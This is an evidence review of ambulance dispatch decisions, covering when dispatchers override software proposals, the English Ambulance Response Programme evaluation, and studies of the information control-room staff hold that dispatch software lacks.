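In 2007, Clawson was affiliated with the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, the body behind the protocol that the study tested. By 2025, at least three of the other four authors were too, and the letter's signatories call themselves the protocol's "stewards". Their interest in the result doesn't make the numbers wrong, but another team could have decided that there were too few upgrades to draw a conclusion. The London result is some evidence against upgrading on a general impression of the call, but much weaker evidence against upgrading because of a specific fact that the scripted questions missed.

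### What dispatchers do when ambulances run short

Records can also show how dispatchers choose between ambulances. Theeuwes, van Houtum and colleagues, in *Formalization and Improvement of Ambulance Dispatching in Brabant-Zuidoost*, tried to work out the rules dispatchers in the region around Eindhoven followed. For each of more than 5,000 past decisions, they assembled data on what the dispatcher could have known, including the urgency of the request, the driving time and status of every available ambulance, and how much coverage the region would lose by sending it.

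They then fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction of which ambulance the dispatcher chose. For most decisions, there were enough ambulances, and the tree predicted about as well as the closest-idle rule, evidently because dispatchers sent the nearest free ambulance. When ambulances were scarce, the tree predicted much better than the rule.

These dispatchers chose an ambulance other than the closest one mainly during shortages, and did so consistently enough for a simple model to predict. These choices are therefore unlikely to have been random mistakes made under pressure. They could still have been bad decisions, since a model can predict bad habits too.

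Theeuwes and colleagues condensed the result into a list of penalties that the model adds to the closest-idle rule. The penalties reflect the risk attached to an ambulance's status, its region and the time left in its shift. In an invented example, an ambulance 6 minutes away whose crew is still at the hospital might get a 4-minute penalty, so the dispatcher would send a free one 8 minutes away.

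These penalties closely match the reasons that *Informatie over proces inzetvoorstel (IV) en voorwaard scheppend (VWS)* gives for departing from a proposal. In eastern Brabant, the software counts an ambulance as a candidate ten minutes after it reaches the hospital, even if the crew hasn't finished there. Dispatchers may pass over such an ambulance, or one that needs cleaning or is near the end of its shift. In Zeeland and the west of Brabant, dispatchers can also allow for the time needed to contact a neighbouring region, which the software leaves out. The Eindhoven region had no working agreement about any of this in its document system, so the tree seems to have recovered unwritten rules that dispatchers shared.

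Many of these overrides therefore correct the same few faults. If the service built the penalties into the software, dispatchers would no longer need to make these corrections by hand. They would also have to stop making them, because otherwise they would count the same delay twice.

The tree can learn only from what somebody has entered in a database. If a dispatcher skips the nearest ambulance because its crew has just radioed in a flat tyre, the choice looks inconsistent in the data. This problem gets worse later in the decision. Wilson and colleagues found that staff on the Welsh critical-care desk used information already in the call list to decide which calls to open and investigate, but the final decision to send a team could draw on several other systems and on sound or video from the scene. A researcher who has only the call list can study the early screening fairly well, but lacks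 some of the information behind the final decision.

### Changing an assignment after the ambulance has left

Theeuwes and colleagues used the dispatchers' learned rules as the baseline for a simulation. This was fairer than using the closest-idle rule, which the dispatchers didn't follow during shortages. Of the four changes the researchers proposed, two together produced a significant improvement.

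One change is to divert an ambulance that is driving to a less urgent patient when a highly urgent request comes in. The other is to recheck current assignments whenever an ambulance finishes a job. Suppose an ambulance sets off on a 12-minute drive and, 4 minutes later, another comes free 5 minutes from the patient. The first still has 8 minutes to go, so sending the second instead saves 3 minutes and frees the first.

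With both changes, the share of highly urgent patients that ambulances reached within the 15-minute target rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 8 more patients in every 1,000. Adding seven eight-hour ambulance shifts a week would produce the same gain. If 7% of arrivals are late, the Dutch average in 2014, the changes would prevent about one late arrival in nine. Places that few stations can reach in time gained the most.

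A dispatcher who is too busy to keep reviewing every assignment could look for a swap each time an ambulance comes free. Software could do this more reliably, though, and the simulation is better evidence for programming it to propose swaps than for trusting dispatchers to find them, because the simulated system checked for one every time. The 0.77 points also cover only highly urgent patients and leave out the extra wait for less urgent patients whose ambulances were diverted.

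### Following the software except when it lacks information

A 2015 pilot in the Dutch region of Flevoland provides some evidence of what happens when dispatchers mostly follow software's proposals. *Ambulance Dispatch Center Pilots Proactive Relocation Policies to Enhance Effectiveness* (Van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the pilot, in which software proposed where to move idle ambulances to improve coverage. An arrow on the screen pointed from an ambulance to the station it should move to. Dispatchers had to follow the arrow unless they had information the software lacked, for example that a shift was about to end or that a routine patient transport would soon need the ambulance.

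Before the pilot, 94.4% of highly urgent patients got an ambulance within 15 minutes. During its four three-week stages, the figure was between 96.0% and 97.3%. Ambulances arrived late to about 82 of 2,565 highly urgent calls, compared with about 144 at the earlier rate. The number of ambulances barely changed, and urgent calls increased.

The difference is too large to plausibly be chance, but there was no comparison group, and the service's results had been slowly improving since 2010. The pilot also concerned where ambulances wait, a decision with less time pressure than an assignment. It still suggests that a service can require dispatchers to follow the software by default, except when information is missing, without doing worse. Some dispatchers disliked the idea of the tool at first. A few of its proposals went against their intuition, but after trying them they thought the results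 were better than with their old way of working.

Dispatchers moved ambulances only as proposed, so they overrode a proposal only by leaving an ambulance where it was. Van Buuren and colleagues don't report the outcomes of those overrides.

Crews' objections were useful too. They said they had to move too often, so the researchers set a minimum benefit for any move the software proposed. The number of moves fell from 480 in the first three weeks to 353 in the next stage, while the share of patients reached on time stayed about the same. The researchers switched to a different algorithm at the same time, so the minimum may not fully explain these results. But if people often resist a certain type of proposal, the software may not account for a burden that they can see.

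### When the software has the wrong position

The case for overriding is clearest when the software has bad data. *Why the Closest Ambulance Cannot be Dispatched* (Dean, 2008) used interviews, dispatch data and observation to study the American city mentioned earlier, where dispatchers had to guess which ambulance was closest when any were away from their stations.

Suppose someone collapses 6 minutes from the local ambulance, which is at its station. Another ambulance, returning from the hospital, is 2 minutes from the patient. Software that uses only station locations will propose the local ambulance. A dispatcher who has just heard the returning crew give its position over the radio should send that crew instead.

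This override is much safer than an upgrade based on a general impression, because the dispatcher can state the missing fact in one sentence, and entering it in the software would change the proposal. A dispatcher who doubts a vehicle's position can likewise ask which piece of data is wrong and whether correcting it would lead to a different ambulance.

A guess about a vehicle's position isn't enough to justify an override. If a correct guess saves as many minutes as a wrong one loses, dispatchers have to be right more than half the time to do better than the software, and the department in Dean's study couldn't tell whether its dispatchers were right that often. If one radio call can establish the vehicle's position, the call is nearly always worth making.

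Dean thought that a policy of sending the closest ambulance was the most important improvement the department could make. Even with live tracking, smaller errors remain. In Brabant and Zeeland, the software gives driving times in whole minutes, so two ambulances that it lists at 8 minutes can be almost a minute apart. Staff there also suspected that it ignored motorway slip roads. An ambulance on the wrong side of a motorway can look very close to a patient but have to drive several kilometres to the next exit.

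### What the rejected ambulance would have done

These records all show which ambulance went and when it arrived, but they seldom contain any evidence of when the rejected ambulance would have arrived or which later patient would have gone without it. When that evidence is missing, a service can count its overrides but can't tell how many minutes they saved or lost.

The service would first have to save each proposal exactly as the dispatcher saw it, with the position, status and estimated driving time of every vehicle on the list, because the original is lost if the software recalculates the list without saving it. The log should also show whether the dispatcher opened the proposal before choosing, how many incidents were waiting and how many ambulances were free, so that a researcher could separate complex events from busy periods.

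The reasons for overrides are harder to collect. *AI Tool voor de regionale meldkamer* (2023), by the Dutch ambulance organisations RAV Brabant MWN, RAV Brabant Zuidoost and Witte Kruis Zeeland, lists requirements for new dispatch software. Dispatchers had to be able to override it by giving a predefined reason, and the service had to get reports of every departure from a proposal. One potential supplier pointed out that recording reasons is only a first step, because somebody has to check the departures before they can serve as reliable data.

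The same organisations gave ten out of ten to the wish that the software add no extra actions to the dispatcher's work. Asking for a reason for an override conflicts with this, especially when several calls are waiting, and a hurried dispatcher may pick whichever reason is at the top of the list. A service might learn more by letting dispatchers override without explanation and asking them about a random sample of overrides before the shift ends.

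An analyst can often use saved ambulance positions to reconstruct the rejected journey. Suppose a dispatcher passes over an ambulance whose crew is still at the hospital and sends one that arrives in 9 minutes. The log shows that the first crew came free 3 minutes later and was 5 minutes' drive from the patient. It could have arrived in 8 minutes, so the override seems to have added a minute. The true delay may be longer, because the crew might have hurried if the dispatcher had called. The analyst can check the driving time against similar journeys that ambulances did make.

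Measuring an override's effect on later patients requires a simulation. Judging the override only by the next call that happened to come in would be unfair, since the dispatcher couldn't have known about that call. Jagtenberg and colleagues proved that even the best possible rule without knowledge of future calls can do arbitrarily badly compared with perfect hindsight. A fairer method starts from the saved ambulance positions, simulates many possible versions of the next few hours under both the dispatcher's choice and the machine's, and compares the averages.

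Neither method can establish how the patient would have fared. For that, a service would need a trial like the Swedish one, where a computer decided at random whether dispatchers saw a risk score. When a dispatcher disagrees with a proposal but considers both options safe, the computer could choose at random between the proposal and the dispatcher's choice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in late arrivals from 20% to 15%, the trial would need about 900 disputed proposals in each group. If response times have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, it would need only about 250 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a one-minute difference in the average.

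A service that doesn't want to randomise can estimate the effect of overrides by comparing its dispatchers. Suppose one dispatcher overrides 30% of proposals and another 10%, and they work similar shifts in the same area. If the first dispatcher's patients wait 12 seconds less on average, the additional overrides, which affect a fifth of incidents, save about a minute each. This estimate is valid only if the dispatchers don't differ in other ways that affect waiting times. For example, the one who overrides more may also be quicker on the radio.

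Crew reports would be the most useful addition to the records on second vehicles. The first crew could record whether it needed the second one and what for, and crews who worked alone could record whether they had needed help. The service would also need to log when the second crew was stood down and whether another patient nearby had to wait in the meantime. It could then replace the illustrative figures in the threshold for a second ambulance with its own.

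## What happened when English services gave dispatchers more time

Until the mid-2010s, English dispatchers had to commit vehicles to most emergencies within about a minute, usually before anyone knew what was wrong. NHS England's Ambulance Response Programme gave them up to four minutes. Several services made the change a year before the others, so researchers could see whether dispatchers with more time and information sent fewer unnecessary vehicles.

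### The eight-minute target

Services at that time sorted calls into three main groups. Red 1 was for cardiac arrests and similar immediate threats to life, Red 2 for other possibly serious conditions such as severe chest pain, and Green for everything else. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a paper for its board, gives the standard as a response within eight minutes to 75% of Red 1 and Red 2 calls. These calls made up about 45% of the work. Green calls had no national target.

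For Red 1 calls, the clock started when the call connected. For all other calls, it started within 60 seconds, compared with 240 seconds today. Call-takers finished assessing only 5% of Red 2 calls in that time. For the rest, a dispatcher who waited for the assessment used up part of the eight minutes allowed for the response.

The clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a car that couldn't take the patient to hospital. Sending a second vehicle could therefore help the service meet its target even when the patient needed only one. Suppose one vehicle has a 60% chance of arriving in time and another has a 50% chance. If their delays are independent, sending both raises the chance of meeting the target to 80%, and the slower one can turn back. The target could justify another vehicle for almost any Red call, unlike the earlier threshold for a second ambulance.

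According to NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017), services sometimes sent three or four vehicles to one call, and one in four vehicles turned back before arriving. Jonathan Benger, who wrote the board paper, says in *What's next for England's ambulance services* that a paramedic in a response car might drive from call to call all day without reaching a patient. When a car did arrive first, the patient could still wait a long time for an ambulance, and the response figures did not include that wait.

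In July 2017, services still using the old categories reached 60.5% of Red 2 patients in time, and NHS England (2017) notes that they had not met the 75% standard since January 2014. The response-time target had little medical basis for most of these patients. *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) found evidence that faster responses save lives in cardiac arrest, which accounts for 0.6% of emergency calls, but found no such evidence for emergency patients in general.

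### Three questions, then up to four minutes

The new process was called "dispatch on disposition", meaning that the dispatcher waits for the result of the assessment. To avoid delaying help for a cardiac arrest, the call-taker first asks three questions, listed in Turner's *The Ambulance Response Programme*: is the patient breathing, is the patient awake, and is the breathing noisy? A vehicle goes at once if the patient isn't breathing or is unconscious with noisy breathing, or if the caller then reports choking or drowning. For everyone else, the dispatcher waits up to 240 seconds for the result, as SECAmb's dispatchers do today.

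The three questions take little time but provide strong evidence. In data from four services, 0.6% of all calls were for cardiac arrests, compared with 16% of the calls marked Red 1 at this stage, mostly on the basis of these questions. The odds of a cardiac arrest were therefore about 33 times as high for calls marked Red 1 as for calls overall. These Red 1 calls included 68% of all cardiac arrests.

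A service can catch more of the urgent calls early if it waits less often. The South Central service found that many of the Red 1 calls it missed began with a report of unconsciousness, breathing problems, a fit or a stroke, so it started sending vehicles to these immediately. This raised the share of Red 1 incidents it caught early from 46% to 77%. But in the four services' data, those descriptions covered about a fifth of all calls, and only 0.4% of those calls were cardiac arrests. Some of the others were also Red 1 emergencies, but many patients who could have waited for a full assessment would get an immediate dispatch.

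The four-minute (240-second) limit came from the South Western service. Its call-takers had finished assessing 32% of Red 2 calls after two minutes, 56% after three, 72% after four and 81% after five. When the service allowed five minutes, some response times got worse. It had tried four minutes for only about two months before moving to five, and the four services in the main comparison used three, so there is little evidence for choosing four minutes over three. NHS England extended the process to the rest of the country in October 2016, with a maximum of four minutes.

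### Comparing pilot and control services

Turner and colleagues at the University of Sheffield analysed weekly data from October 2014 to March 2016. Four pilot services (North East, South Central, West Midlands and Yorkshire) began waiting for the assessment in October 2015. Four control services, including SECAmb, kept the 60-second rule.

The researchers used a controlled before-and-after time series. For each measure, they tested whether the pilot services' figures jumped or shifted to a new trend after the change, compared with the control services. They adjusted for season, call and incident numbers, and the hours crews lost waiting at hospitals. Demand and hospital delays were both rising, so simply comparing the pilot services before and after October 2015 would have been misleading.

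A second analysis added London and the South Western service, which had started giving dispatchers more time in February 2015. London had made several other changes that year, so the comparison without these two services is easier to interpret.

### Fewer vehicles sent, most of them ones that would have turned back

The researchers counted how many vehicles dispatchers assigned to each incident and how many arrived. They made both counts for all responders, including volunteers, and again for the service's own vehicles alone. The table gives the changes for the services' own vehicles in the main comparison. Green 2 was the less urgent group that all ten services used.

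| Type of incident | Change in vehicles assigned per 100 incidents | Change in vehicles arriving per 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 10 fewer | 6 fewer |
| Red 2 | 6 fewer | No significant change |
| Green 2 | 12 fewer | 2 fewer |

For Red 2 and Green 2 incidents, most of the vehicles that dispatchers stopped sending would never have reached the patient. These patients got about as many vehicles as before, and fewer crews set off only to turn back. Some of the reduction may have come from fewer swaps, since a dispatcher who diverts the first vehicle and sends a replacement presumably also adds an assignment to the incident.

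The drop in the number of vehicles arriving at Red 1 calls is harder to explain, because these calls were still supposed to get an immediate response. Some of these patients were in cardiac arrest and may have needed two crews. The evaluation didn't measure whether the extra vehicles would have been useful.

The evaluation's summary reports a benefit on all 12 measures of vehicle use, but its detailed results show a reduction on only 10. The other two measured vehicles arriving at Red 2 incidents. No change there is arguably better than a reduction, because it suggests that dispatchers cut waste without sending patients less help.

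Turner and colleagues estimated that the change could free 10,243 vehicles a week across England. They multiplied each reduction in assignments by the national number of incidents of that type, which gave 357 vehicles for Red 1, 3,900 for Red 2 and 5,986 for Green 2. That is about one vehicle for every 12 incidents.

The estimate counts assignments regardless of how long they lasted. If a cancelled trip typically lasted five minutes, 10,243 of them would take up about 850 vehicle-hours a week. Ending these unnecessary trips would then recover about 7% as much time as ending delays in handing over patients at hospitals, which cost services around 11,700 hours a week in 2016.

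### Who waited less and who waited more

The share of Red 2 patients reached within eight minutes rose by 6.6 percentage points compared with the control services (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 9.8). With London and the South Western service included, the gain was 5.8 points.

But the clock could now start later. An ambulance that arrives nine and a half minutes after the call misses the eight-minute target by 30 seconds if the clock starts after one minute, but meets it if the clock starts after two. Turner and colleagues consider the gain real because the pilot services also waited to send vehicles, while the control services could send them before the clock started. It may be a real gain against the standard, but the median time from the call to the first arrival did not change for Red 2 patients.

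The Red 2 figures also made the pilot services look worse than they were. NHS South, Central and West's *Ambulance Response Programme (ARP) Impact Assessment* explains that some services automatically classed a call as Red 2 if a vehicle arrived before the questioning ended. This happened less often when dispatchers waited for the assessment, so the Red 2 figures included fewer very fast arrivals.

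The slowest responses are better evidence of a benefit to patients. The researchers measured them from the moment the call connected, so starting the clock later could not affect them. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of Red 2 patients got a response, fell by 167 seconds when the change began, then by about 8 more seconds each week. The initial fall is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 60 to 273 seconds. When the researchers included London and the South Western service, they found only a gradual improvement.

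Dispatchers assigned the median Red 2 patient's vehicle about a minute later, but it arrived no later, so journeys probably became shorter. Dispatchers may have had a nearby vehicle free more often because they had not already sent it to someone who didn't need it.

Green 2 patients fared worse, although more than half of the estimated saving in vehicles came from Green 2 incidents. Their median wait for a dispatcher to assign a vehicle grew by almost five minutes, and their median wait for it to arrive grew by two and a half. Dispatchers now had a finished assessment for more of the Red 2 calls and may have served those first. NHS South, Central and West point out that Green 2 included patients with drug overdoses and possible hip fractures, for whom delay carries some risk.

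### Whether waiting was safe

The pilot services reviewed incident reports, audited calls and reported possible safety problems every week. They found no serious or adverse incidents caused by the change. One service investigated a delayed response and attributed it to the call-taker's actions. By March 2017, NHS England put the number of calls covered at more than 10 million.

That makes frequent, obvious harm unlikely. It is weaker evidence against small or delayed harms, because a case would count only if someone noticed it and connected it with the new process. The evaluation did not follow patients through hospital, and there were too few cardiac arrests each month to detect a modest change in survival.

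Extra assessment time did not appear to make London's call-takers worse at recognising the most urgent patients. They classed 93.8% of cardiac arrests as Red 1 or Red 2 in the year before the change and 94.4% in the year after. After London added the three opening questions in January 2017, the average time to identify a possible cardiac arrest fell from 65 seconds to 35. Turner and colleagues calculated that a similar improvement everywhere could save 272 more lives a year, but this assumes that identifying an arrest half a minute sooner also gets help to the patient half a minute sooner.

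### More information or a different incentive

The pilot services gave dispatchers more information and, at the same time, stopped penalising them for waiting. West Midlands also trained its dispatch teams to hold off until they knew how urgent a call was likely to be. The evaluation can't separate the effects of these changes. A dispatcher might send fewer vehicles after learning that the patient has a sprained wrist, or because the clock hasn't started.

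A later stage of the programme suggests that the eight-minute target itself affected how many vehicles services assigned. From April 2016, three services that already had the longer assessment time tried new call categories. The first version cut the share of calls with an eight-minute target from about half to under a tenth. The services assigned between 4 and 10 fewer vehicles per 100 patients taken to hospital. There was no control group, though, and West Midlands was also replacing response cars with ambulances, which reduces the need to send a second vehicle for transport.

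Services were not assigned to the pilot at random, and each group had only four, so unusual events at one or two could have affected the averages. When the researchers analysed the pilot services individually, most measures did not change in a consistent direction.

For a dispatcher under time pressure, the results support waiting for the assessment before adding a vehicle, if the opening questions have ruled out an immediate threat to life. They don't support withholding a second crew once the assessment shows the patient needs one. They also can't show how often dispatchers should override software, because the trial didn't compare dispatchers' choices with a machine's proposals.

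Some control-room staff disliked waiting when they "knew" a call would turn out to be Red. London's records of upgraded priorities give some reason to doubt that they were usually right. Still, in a survey, 68% of the control-room staff who answered the question thought the process had helped them send multiple vehicles less often. Among ambulance crews, 64.5% thought they were turning back less often and 35.5% thought they were turning back more often.

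### Vehicles per incident since the reform

In July 2017, NHS England announced that it would replace the eight-minute target. The target for the most urgent group, Category 1, is now an average response time of seven minutes. An average gives services less reason to send several vehicles just to beat a cut-off, because shortening a wait from 12 minutes to 11 lowers the average as much as shortening one from 8 to 7. For less urgent patients who go to hospital, the clock stops only when the vehicle that will take them there arrives, so sending a car first no longer improves the figures.

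A car can still stop the main clock in Category 1, which made up about a tenth of incidents in June 2026. Hearnshaw (2026), in *Quarterly National Ambulance Data Report*, counted 27,171 incidents a day that month. Services are still under pressure to get any vehicle to Category 1 patients quickly, because their average response was 8 minutes 5 seconds and the standard is seven minutes. Services last met that standard in early 2021, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026). But an early first vehicle is also most likely to matter for these patients.

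*Ambulance Quality Indicators Systems Indicators for May 2026* (2026) confirms that England's monthly statistics still include the number of vehicles that services allocate to incidents. East Midlands data from 2019 give a rough idea of the level after the reform, about 1.18 vehicles per call. If that many arrived and one in four of those sent had turned back, dispatchers would have sent about 1.57 vehicles per call, and 39 per 100 calls would have turned back. The pilot's reduction of 6 to 12 assignments per 100 incidents would have removed only part of that waste.

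Today, a shortage of ambulances often delays help much longer than the assessment does. NHS Providers gives an average Category 2 response time of 28 minutes 57 seconds for February 2026. If no ambulance will be free for 20 minutes, four minutes of questions don't delay the response, and the answers can help the dispatcher decide who should get the next ambulance.

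## What dispatchers say the machine does not know

Control-room logs rarely include the reason for an override, so the easiest way to learn it is to ask dispatchers or watch them work. Studies that did this in Sweden, Wales and New Zealand describe information that people in control rooms use and software lacks. They report what dispatchers believe they add, but don't show whether patients do better as a result.

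### Too few ambulances in Sweden

Hill and colleagues interviewed 13 Swedish dispatchers about ambulance shortages. All had at least a year's experience and had volunteered, so they may have been more experienced or engaged than most dispatchers. The study doesn't include a count of how many held each view.

The earlier example, a choice between an ambulance 30 minutes away and a nearer one that will soon be free, comes from one of these interviews. Software could make the same choice if it could predict when the nearer crew will finish. Dispatchers said they predicted this from each ambulance's status and the time it had already spent on a job. Suppose the nearer ambulance will reach the patient in 20 minutes if the dispatcher's prediction is right and in 48 minutes if it is wrong. Waiting for it saves 10 minutes or loses 18, so the prediction has to be right more than 64% of the time for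 waiting to save time on average. A dispatcher who has just spoken to the crew may well be that reliable, but one who relies on how long such jobs usually take may not be, and the software could use the same average.

The dispatchers interviewed described coverage as a constant concern, which bears on the worry that a dispatcher focused on one patient will overlook it. Some used planned assignments to move ambulances towards poorly covered areas, while keeping them free to break off for a more urgent call. Sending a more distant ambulance for this reason might look odd to someone who saw only the planned job. Still, dispatchers who care about coverage may not estimate it well, because they have to guess how likely the next call is in each area, while software can calculate it from past calls.

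Patients who don't need an immediate response go into an electronic queue, which some dispatchers call the waiting room. Software can sort the queue by priority level, but that level may have been set during the original call, and a patient who was stable at 6 p.m. may be much sicker by 7. Dispatchers said they kept checking, with help from nurses, whether anything had changed, and raised a patient's priority if necessary. The queue can grow within minutes when several top-priority calls come in together, which is also when dispatchers have the least time to check it.

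In the trial by Spangler and colleagues, dispatchers without a risk score picked the sickest waiting patient only a little more often than chance would have, and they showed no sign of improving over nearly four years. Compared with the dispatchers, the software more often gave priority to patients with breathing difficulties, infections or fever, and to elderly people with general complaints. That a patient sounded worse on the first call is therefore a weak reason to override the software's order. The case for an override is much stronger if a nurse rings back and learns that the patient can no longer finish a sentence, because the original score couldn't have included that.

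Hill and colleagues also report that experience made dispatchers more tolerant of uncertainty and less prone to "reactive over-allocation", which means sending too many vehicles in response to an alarming call. A new dispatcher may send a second ambulance partly to relieve their own worry. If experience corrects this, the second ambulances that veterans send should be needed more often than those that beginners send.

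Nobody in the study measured this, but an ambulance service could, by comparing new and experienced dispatchers on similar incidents and counting the second crews that had nothing to do and the first crews that had to call for help. If experienced dispatchers send fewer unnecessary crews without leaving more patients waiting for backup, experience has improved their judgement. If more patients wait, they may only have become less cautious.

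### Calls that need a listener

The Swedish dispatchers liked automation for its speed but did not want it for every call. One named psychiatry, suicide and assault as cases "where you may need to listen" and objected to sending an ambulance automatically. Hill and colleagues recommend automating the fast, simple functions and routing calls like these to a person.

Their article doesn't specify what the dispatcher would listen for. In an assault, it could be whether the attacker is still in the room, in which case the crew may have to wait nearby for the police. If someone is threatening suicide, it matters whether they have already taken an overdose and whether a siren outside would make things worse. A code for "assault" or "psychiatric problem" may not include any of this.

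Listening before sending anything is also risky, because someone who has taken an overdose can lose consciousness while the dispatcher is still trying to understand the situation. The details often affect how the crew should approach, or who should go with them, more than whether an ambulance should go. In those cases, the dispatcher can send the ambulance and keep listening while it is on its way, provided somebody can contact the crew before they arrive. Waiting makes more sense if the details might show that the patient needs a different service.

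### Three decisions at the Welsh critical care desk

Wilson and colleagues spent more than 50 hours with the staff of the Welsh critical care desk, then recorded another 22 hours of their work in detail. Each day, the desk's clinician and allocator pick about 15 of nearly 2,000 calls for a specialist team. The ambulance service handles every call as usual, so a patient the desk's staff overlook still gets the ordinary response.

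They narrow the list in three steps. First, they decide whether to open a call, based on a single line that shows details such as the dispatch code, the patient's approximate age and a few words from the call-taker. They open more than half of the calls, or at least one every 90 seconds on average.

Next, they decide whether to seek information from the scene. They can listen to the call, type questions for the call-taker to ask, ring the caller back or speak to a crew that has already arrived. They do this for fewer than 2% of calls. Finally, they decide whether to send a team, based on what they have learned and whether a team can get there in time.

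Staff didn't want software to suggest which calls should get a team, because they would have to check what it had picked up and who had said it. A paramedic's report that a patient isn't breathing means more than a passer-by's. One staff member said a colleague could explain a judgement in a few words and was easy to challenge. Staff expected software to give long explanations and misunderstand their questions. But they were only imagining such a system, and a well-designed one might answer briefly.

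Dispatchers' objection that the machine lacks information is harder to resolve through better design. The skills and equipment recorded for an ambulance crew often differ from what the crew has. Staff also learn during the shift which hospital is short of space and which team has faulty equipment, and they keep this in their heads or on paper. Typing in every change would take attention away from patients.

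Staff also draw conclusions from what they hear. If someone reports that a child is choking and a baby is crying in the background, the clinician will ask whether that baby is the patient. After a road accident, they may ask how far the cyclist was thrown or whether the van has a dent. Software that used only the call-taker's notes would have no record of the crying, and it would have a record of the dent only if somebody asked about it.

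Wilson and colleagues think software would be most useful in the first step, as a simple score next to each call. The call list already contains the necessary data, and a clinician could quickly check whether a sample of the scores made sense. The list is also hard for people to watch, because it holds about 100 calls at quiet times and can reach 250 at busy ones, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. When both people are busy with other tasks, nobody looks at it for a few minutes, or sometimes for more than half an hour.

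The same software could help with the first step, choosing which calls to open, and be useless for the last, deciding whether to send a team. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 90% of the 15 calls a day that need a team, and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag about 212 calls, of which only 13 or 14 would need a team. If each flag were a suggestion to send one, about 94% of the suggestions would be wrong. If staff used the flags only to choose which calls to open first, they could find most of the important calls among 212 instead of more than 1,000. They could ignore a flag, or open a call that has none, with one click.

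Help at the first step can still fail. The service once let call-takers flag calls that might interest the desk, but they flagged many that didn't need a team and missed many that did, and the service eventually removed the feature. The staff's preference for early help also strongly influenced the recommendation, so the recommendation is partly a judgement about what they would accept.

The study can't show how good the staff's decisions are. Records show whether a team gave specialist treatment, but they count patients as untreated if they died before the team could treat them or only needed close monitoring on the way to hospital. When no team goes, the service rarely learns whether one would have helped. The right decision also depends on how busy the desk is, because spending longer on one call leaves staff less time for the others.

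How much of what people keep in their heads reaches the allocator also depends on who else is at the desk. Wilson and colleagues compared the busiest hours of two shifts in which the same allocator worked with a different colleague. Staff volunteered 20 of their 24 exchanges about the overall situation in one shift, but only 4 of 29 in the other, where the rest were questions and answers. If a colleague knows that a team is about to come free but doesn't mention it, the allocator may be no better informed than the software.

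### A map without moving ambulances

Software that holds only part of the information dispatchers need can also make their job harder. Wong and colleagues surveyed 24 dispatchers at two New Zealand control rooms, 10 at a southern centre with an old text-based system and 14 at a northern one with a newer system that had a map. The dispatchers rated 38 possible sources of difficulty on two five-point scales, one for how much each complicated their work and one for how often it occurred. The researchers added the two ratings, so the highest possible score was 10.

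| Source of difficulty | Southern centre (text) | Northern centre (map) |
|---|---|---|
| Locating ambulances on the move | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Finding the quickest additional ambulance | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Finding the quickest ambulance | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Determining an incident's priority | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Finding the next quickest ambulance, which a dispatcher has to do before sending a second vehicle, seemed harder in the centre with the map. The map showed ambulances at stations, incidents and other fixed points but not while they were driving, so dispatchers had to track the moving ones in their heads. Wong and colleagues suggest that this partial help made the work harder than it needed to be. The northern centre had software that did all the work of setting priorities, and its dispatchers found that task easier than the southern dispatchers did.

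But the northern centre was also much busier and had a denser road network. It handled over 100,000 emergency calls a year with 74 ambulances, about 1,350 calls per ambulance, compared with about 420 in the south. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may have combined with the map's limits to cause the difficulty, and the survey can't separate their effects from those of the map.

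Some of the differences may be chance. With 38 comparisons, about two would look statistically significant even if the centres were identical. The result for the quickest additional ambulance was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the one for the quickest ambulance was not significant. The result for ambulances on the move was much stronger (p = 0.002). The difference for providing coverage was also very large, but the southern score was 1.89, which is below the lowest possible total of 2 if both scales start at 1, so that figure is probably wrong.

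Live tracking shows where ambulances are, but not what dispatchers plan to do with them. In New Zealand, dispatchers sometimes planned to send an ambulance to a particular patient as soon as it finished its current job, but often didn't enter the plan until they carried it out, because plans changed so frequently. In some control rooms, dispatchers kept track of such plans by arranging printed call tickets on the desk. Software that doesn't have the plan may propose the same ambulance for someone else. The dispatcher then has a reason to override, unless the new patient needs the ambulance more.

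### Which information should change the assignment

A fact can matter to the patient but give no reason to send a different ambulance. HMP Global Learning Network's *DISPATCHERS VS. MPDS; UNUSUAL DNR ORDERS; `VERTICAL` RESPONSE TIMES* (2007) summarises a New York study by Silverman and colleagues, in which crews who had arrived at the address took a median of 2.8 minutes to reach patients in residential buildings and half a minute to reach those outdoors. Someone in a tower block therefore waits longer, but the extra wait is about the same whichever ambulance comes. The building becomes a reason to override if, for example, the lift is broken and one crew can't carry the patient down alone.

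Information about crews is more likely to change which ambulance should go, because it usually affects only one ambulance. If an ambulance's defibrillator is broken, somebody should enter that in the software, since it could affect every proposal until the end of the shift. A crew's message that they need five more minutes at the hospital may be out of date before anyone has typed it in, so the dispatcher will often have to allow for it by overriding the proposal.

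Information from the scene can change decisions too. In *Live video from bystanders' smartphones to medical dispatchers in real emergencies*, Linderoth, Lippert and colleagues (2021) studied calls in Copenhagen, where call-takers could ask callers to stream video from their phones. Call-takers had to choose a response before starting the video, so that a failed connection wouldn't delay help. The video changed their assessment of the patient in 51.1% of the calls. They thought the patient was less seriously ill than before in 38.2% of calls and more seriously ill in 12.9%.

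Staff changed the response in 27.5% of the calls with video, compared with 16.3% of earlier calls without it. They chose when to use video, often for calls about children or unconscious patients, which may explain part of the difference. After adjustment for the patient's age and sex and the type of problem, the odds of a change were still 1.58 times as high with video. Linderoth and colleagues didn't test whether the changes were right.

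These results support overriding a proposal because of something a person has seen, but they also show that impressions from a phone call can be unreliable. Staff said they downgraded the response about twice as often as they upgraded it. If the same is true of second vehicles, a dispatcher who wants to add one because the patient sounds terrible will more often decide against it after seeing the patient than find that the situation is even worse. Where video is available, it may be worth asking for it before sending the second crew, as long as the first is already on its way.

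A caller's own worry also helps somewhat to predict hospital admission. In *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage*, 11,338 people who rang a Copenhagen medical helpline rated their worry from 1 to 5 before speaking to anyone. Within 48 hours, 11.3% of those who chose 5 were in hospital, compared with 5.1% of all callers.

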